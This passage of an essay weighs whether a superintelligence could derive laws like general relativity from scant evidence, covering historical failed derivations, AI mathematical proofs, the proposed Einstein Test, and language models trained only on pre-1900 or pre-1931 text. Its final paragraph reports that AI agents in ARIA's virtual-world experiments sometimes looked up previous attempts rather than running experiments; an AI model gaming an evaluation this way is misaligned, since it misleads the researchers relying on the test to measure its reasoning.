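The reasoner might learn more from light than from the fall. In the discussion under *That Alien Message*, one reader said a video of a falling rock could reveal the density of the air from its drag on the rock, the design of the camera from lens flare, and the composition of the light source from its spectrum. Others later suggested that the spectrum of a hot object could lead to quantum theory, as it did for Planck, or that the behaviour of light could lead to Maxwell's equations, then to special relativity and general relativity.

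However, an ordinary camera records only three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and light with very different spectra can produce the same three. For example, pure yellow light can look identical to a mixture of red and green. titotal objected that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from three points, and the reader who had raised the idea agreed that the problem would be much easier with a spectrograph.

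Even a reasoner that somehow reached special relativity would have to choose between Einstein's theory of gravity and Nordström's. Both are consistent with the falling apple, and astronomers had to observe Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight to decide between them.

### What each side defended

Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence shown three webcam frames of a falling apple would take general relativity seriously as a hypothesis, while titotal argued that three frames could not make the theory probable. Both may be right. A superintelligence that had studied curved spaces for their own sake might well write down Einstein's equations and think of gravity when it saw the apple fall. But it could have written down the equations without seeing the frames, so the frames would have contributed little.

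It is less clear whether the theory would get a probability large enough to matter. The apple's motion gives it no advantage over simpler laws. It could gain an advantage only if a universe with general relativity accounts for everything else in the frames more briefly than its rivals do, and nobody has shown that it does. The critics have good reason to deny that three frames could establish the theory, but Yudkowsky never said they could.

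The dispute also has limited bearing on real AI systems, as titotal acknowledged, because no real system would have so little information. One with internet access, for example, could read Einstein's papers.

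## Whether the historical failures count against that claim

Titotal's argument against the webcam claim is based on what three frames of video contain. Another argument is based on the history of physics. Descartes, Kant, Eddington and Dirac were exceptional reasoners, but each reached false conclusions when he went beyond what observation supported. They failed for lack of evidence rather than because of poor reasoning. Better reasoning would not have given them that evidence, so a superintelligence with equally little evidence would fail too.

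Exceptional reasoners did try, although they did not all try the same thing. Eddington claimed to calculate the constants of physics, while Kant left them to measurement. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### What reasoning adds to evidence

An astronomer cannot work out by thought alone whether Saturn takes 29 years or 90 to go round the Sun. But how much people learn from an observation depends on how well they reason about it. Descartes, for example, never worked out what periods his vortices implied. A better reasoner in his place could have seen that a simple vortex does not fit Kepler's law, which was already 25 years old. Similarly, astronomers had known for more than half a century that Mercury's orbit turns faster than Newton's theory predicts before Einstein explained why.

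Reasoning can also lead people to new evidence, as it did when Lee and Yang noticed that nobody had tested mirror symmetry for the weak force. So the premise that better reasoning does not supply evidence is most likely to hold for a reasoner that cannot ask for experiments, such as one that sees only three frames of video.

### Why the derivations failed

The premise that these thinkers failed for lack of evidence is true in only some cases. The table sorts the main cases by what went wrong. Some belong in more than one row, such as Eddington's, because he made several kinds of mistake.

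| What went wrong | Examples | Would greater intelligence help? |
|---|---|---|
| An error of reasoning | Descartes' rules of collision; Hegel on Richer's pendulum; Eddington's step from 136 array entries to the strength of a force; Einstein and Grossmann's rejection of nearly correct equations | Yes |
| Valid reasoning from a false premise | Kant's conservation of matter; Dirac's weakening gravity; the steady-state theory; the simplest SU(5) theory | It could reduce confidence in the premise |
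| A choice among consistent alternatives | Kant's use of Euclid's geometry and his rule for adding speeds; Milne's expanding universe; Nordström's theory of gravity | Not without an observation that separates them |
| Agreement with bad data | Eddington's Hubble constant and his first proton-electron mass ratio | Partly |

A better reasoner could have caught the errors of reasoning without new measurements. Leibniz found one of Descartes' errors by comparing two rules on paper. Einstein and Grossmann rejected nearly correct equations because of a mistake that Einstein could have found by calculation. Zahavy thinks current AI systems could in principle find an error like this by trying different subsets of the assumptions.

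However, removing an error does not always lead to the truth. If Eddington had admitted that nothing connected his 136 array entries with the force between two charges, he would have had no value for the fine-structure constant. A superintelligence would probably not have announced that the constant's inverse was exactly 137, but it might still have been unable to derive the measured value of about 137.036.

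When the premises are false, greater intelligence would mostly help by suggesting alternatives. Astronomers already suspected in 1937 that nuclear fusion powers the stars, so a better reasoner might have thought of Dicke's explanation for Dirac's large numbers then, since it is based on the lifetimes of stars. It would then have had two explanations and less reason to believe that gravity weakens over time. To find out which was right, it would still have needed something like the Viking measurements of the distance to Mars.

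Greater intelligence helps least when several consistent theories fit everything anyone has observed. Milne's premises allowed almost any history of expansion, and Ignatowski's argument left one speed to be determined by experiment. In some cases, more data would not help either. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Lorentz explained Michelson and Morley's failure to detect the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide its effect. In its final form, his theory made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, so physicists who preferred Einstein's needed other reasons, such as that it did not require an ether nobody could detect.

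A good reasoner can sometimes tell that data are wrong. On the simplest assumptions, the Hubble constant that Eddington matched implied that the universe was younger than the Earth, according to geological evidence available by the 1940s. Anyone could have inferred from this conflict that something was wrong, but finding the mistake required Baade's observations.

The problem of choosing among consistent alternatives is therefore the part of the argument from history that applies to any reasoner, however intelligent. Logic is enough to show that such alternatives exist, since inverse-square and inverse-cube laws of gravity are both consistent. History shows that they also arise in practice, as Nordström's theory did.

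### Objections to the argument

The historical cases are poor evidence of how often such derivations succeed, because writers chose them for having failed. Including the successes helps, but still does not give a reliable rate. For example, one of at least seven relativistic theories of gravity survived, but that count leaves out every idea that a physicist dropped before publishing it, and gravity may not be typical. This selection problem does not affect the point about consistent alternatives, which would hold even if most derivations had succeeded.

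Another objection is that people consider very few hypotheses. Einstein proposed three theories of gravity in about four years, while a superintelligence might examine millions. A longer list would be much more likely to include the true theory, but it would also include more false theories that fit the data. Suppose a million theories make predictions for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit that are spread evenly between −50 and 50 arcseconds per century. A measurement of 43, accurate to within 1 arcsecond, would leave about 20,000 of them. Suppose their predictions for the bending of starlight are spread evenly between 0 and 2 arcseconds, independently of their predictions for Mercury. A measurement accurate to within 0.1 arcseconds would then leave about 2,000. If the reasoner ranked these by simplicity, general relativity might well come near the top. A wide search therefore helps, provided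 that the reasoner has measurements like these.

Defenders of the modern claim can also point out that it allows some data, whereas Eddington's imaginary intelligence had none. The difference is real, but the amount of data matters less than whether rival theories predict different data. The single figure of 43 arcseconds per century rules out Nordström's theory, while millions of pixels showing a falling apple do not. Anyone who claims that a few observations are enough should therefore be able to name the ones that would rule out the alternatives.

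The most practical objection is that a real AI system would start with the whole scientific literature. It would have Kepler's law, Eötvös's measurements and the results of particle accelerators, so the failures of people who lacked that evidence would be weak evidence of what it could do. This seems right for any question that existing measurements can answer, including those whose answers nobody has noticed yet. But some questions in physics are open because rival theories differ only where nobody has been able to measure. Until somebody did the experiment, the system would be in the same position on those questions as a physicist in 1914 who had never heard of Mercury's orbit.

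### What AI proofs show

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) describes two recent successes of AI in mathematics. An OpenAI model combined techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed. Mathematicians could not at first see why the counterexample worked, but they later explained it geometrically and generalised it.

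These results are strong evidence that AI can now outdo human experts at deduction, so we should expect it to avoid many of the reasoning errors in the table. But they are not evidence that AI can do physics without observation, because mathematical theorems can be proved from axioms without observing the world. Mathematicians can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to confirm that a conclusion follows from a set of axioms. As Shalyt and colleagues point out, Lean is not designed to detect when the axioms themselves need replacing.

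Better deduction could still get more out of existing measurements. If an AI could calculate the quark masses for many solutions of string theory, it could rule out most of those solutions by comparing the results with masses that experimenters measured long ago.

### The Einstein test

Withholding a known discovery from an AI is one way to test how far reasoning can get. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. He suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity.

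The choice of year affects what a success would show. In his 1907 review, Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so that idea could be in the model's training data. If the model found the equations, it would have done what Einstein did between 1912 and 1915, but this would not show that it could produce the principle without being given it.

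In May 2026 five researchers published a more detailed procedure, which they call the Einstein Test. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough without telling the AI's developers which one. The committee gives the AI the knowledge available at the time and describes the problems scientists faced then, without hinting at which facts turned out to matter. The AI may ask for experiments, and the experts supply the results of any that scientists of the period did or could have done. The AI passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better.

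This tests scientific research rather than reasoning from a few observations, because the AI can collect more evidence whenever it needs to. An AI that stopped at Nordström's theory would fail, even if it had reasoned as well as Einstein up to that point. To pass, it would have to ask for evidence that distinguished Nordström's theory from Einstein's, or notice that astronomers already had some.

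### Models trained on old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried a version of this with a project called Machina Mirabilis. His main model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he then used reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, to train it to reason about observations that contradicted the physics of the time. These included radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a lift.

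The model occasionally came close to a modern idea. Its answer to a question about the photoelectric effect described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta. But 张 reports that the model mostly failed, and tended to imitate the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

Hla's choice of prompts also gave the model some help. Physicists in 1900 had many unsolved problems, and he picked ones that he knew had led to quantum theory and relativity. Choosing the premises this way was a form of empirical input, so even a correct answer would have depended partly on what Hla knew.

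Keeping later knowledge out of the training text is difficult too. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* acknowledges that the standard version of the model was trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a separate version that Hla trained to avoid this. He also made a model with a 1905 cutoff. According to *GPT-1905*, that model's knowledge includes Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity.

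*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its developers filtered out documents that seemed too modern, but an earlier version could still name laws that President Franklin Roosevelt signed after 1932. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can enter the training data through a wrongly dated document or a modern editor's introduction to an old book. If this model produced a discovery from the 1930s, its developers would first have to check that the discovery was not in the training data.

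### Why these models are weak evidence

The failures of such small models are very weak evidence of what the best current systems could do. When Levine and colleagues showed example programs in Python, a language invented long after 1930, to talkie, its only correct programs were single lines or slight changes to the examples. In one success, it replaced a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it. This is impressive for a model that has never read about digital computers, but a model at this level would not be expected to find general relativity.

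Part of the problem is the quality of the text. Computers transcribed most of it from scanned pages and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that with the same amount of computing, a model trained on such transcriptions reached only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

There is also not enough old text to train a model as capable as today's best. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. The best systems of 2026 are far more capable. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports on a study of 250 answers by AI models that had been marked wrong on physics tests. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere found that only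 12 were genuine physics errors and that most of the problems were in the tests. After they corrected faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent. But these systems cannot take Hassabis's test, because their training data includes Einstein's work.

An experiment on planetary orbits has a similar limitation. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model to predict the motion of planets in simulated systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned to predict orbits, but when they tested whether it had found the law of gravity, it gave different wrong laws for different systems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* took the result to mean that AI models were not ready to make scientific discoveries. The experiment does show that good predictions are possible without the correct law, as Ptolemy's astronomy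 showed long before. But the researchers built this model only to predict orbits, so its failure does not show that a general system that can propose and test laws would fail too.

### Whether AI can find new principles

Zahavy argues that current language models have a more basic weakness than size. He thinks AI is good at *induction*, which finds a rule from many examples, and *deduction*, which works out what a rule implies, but not at *abduction*, which invents an explanation for something surprising. In his view, a modern language model given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity, but it could not have come up with those assumptions.

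Zahavy's main reason is that Newton's theory left almost no errors to learn from. A system that looked only for a better fit to the data would have had little reason to replace it, and might have explained Mercury's orbit by adding an unseen planet, as Le Verrier did. Einstein instead imagined what a person in a falling lift would feel. Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated world to act in, where it could, for example, cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

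Zahavy is probably right that fitting data would not have been enough, but he does not show that language models can only fit data. The lift can be described in words, and a system that reads about falling people and accelerating rockets might notice the similarity without feeling anything. Mullainathan considers the disproof of Erdős's conjecture a genuine conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions, although he adds that it was combining ideas from the existing literature. Zahavy's argument also concerns present language models, whereas a superintelligence could by definition invent explanations at least as well as Einstein.

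Shalyt and colleagues divide discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, and find that no AI has yet made a discovery of the last kind. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which ideas are worth years of work rather than to a lack of creativity, since a computer can easily produce many new ideas. Good physicists rarely write down how they make this judgment, so language models have few examples to learn from. Training also pushes the models towards the consensus of a field, whereas Einstein kept working on relativity for a decade.

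The claim fits the history of failed derivations fairly well. Eddington had plenty of new ideas and persisted with them for 15 years, but he was a poor judge of which were worth pursuing. But Shalyt and colleagues go too far when they say that Einstein sought empirical support only after he had a theory that satisfied his principles. He used Mercury's orbit to help reject his 1913 theory, so he judged his ideas partly by observation.

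They also suggest a way to test whether discovery is limited by reasoning or by evidence, which the argument from history cannot settle by itself. Researchers could put an AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, or withhold a historical discovery from it. If it found the laws in the artificial worlds but made no comparable discovery in the real one, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated or too hard to test. If it failed in the artificial worlds despite having enough data to identify the laws, its reasoning would be at fault.

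The British research agency ARIA (2026) has begun experiments of this kind. Its AI scientist, Albert, gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to work out the rules of a virtual world. In early runs, when old records were visible, AI agents sometimes tried to look up previous attempts instead of running new experiments. ARIA learned that agents will use any information they can reach, so a correct theory is evidence of good reasoning only if the agent could not have found the answer another way.
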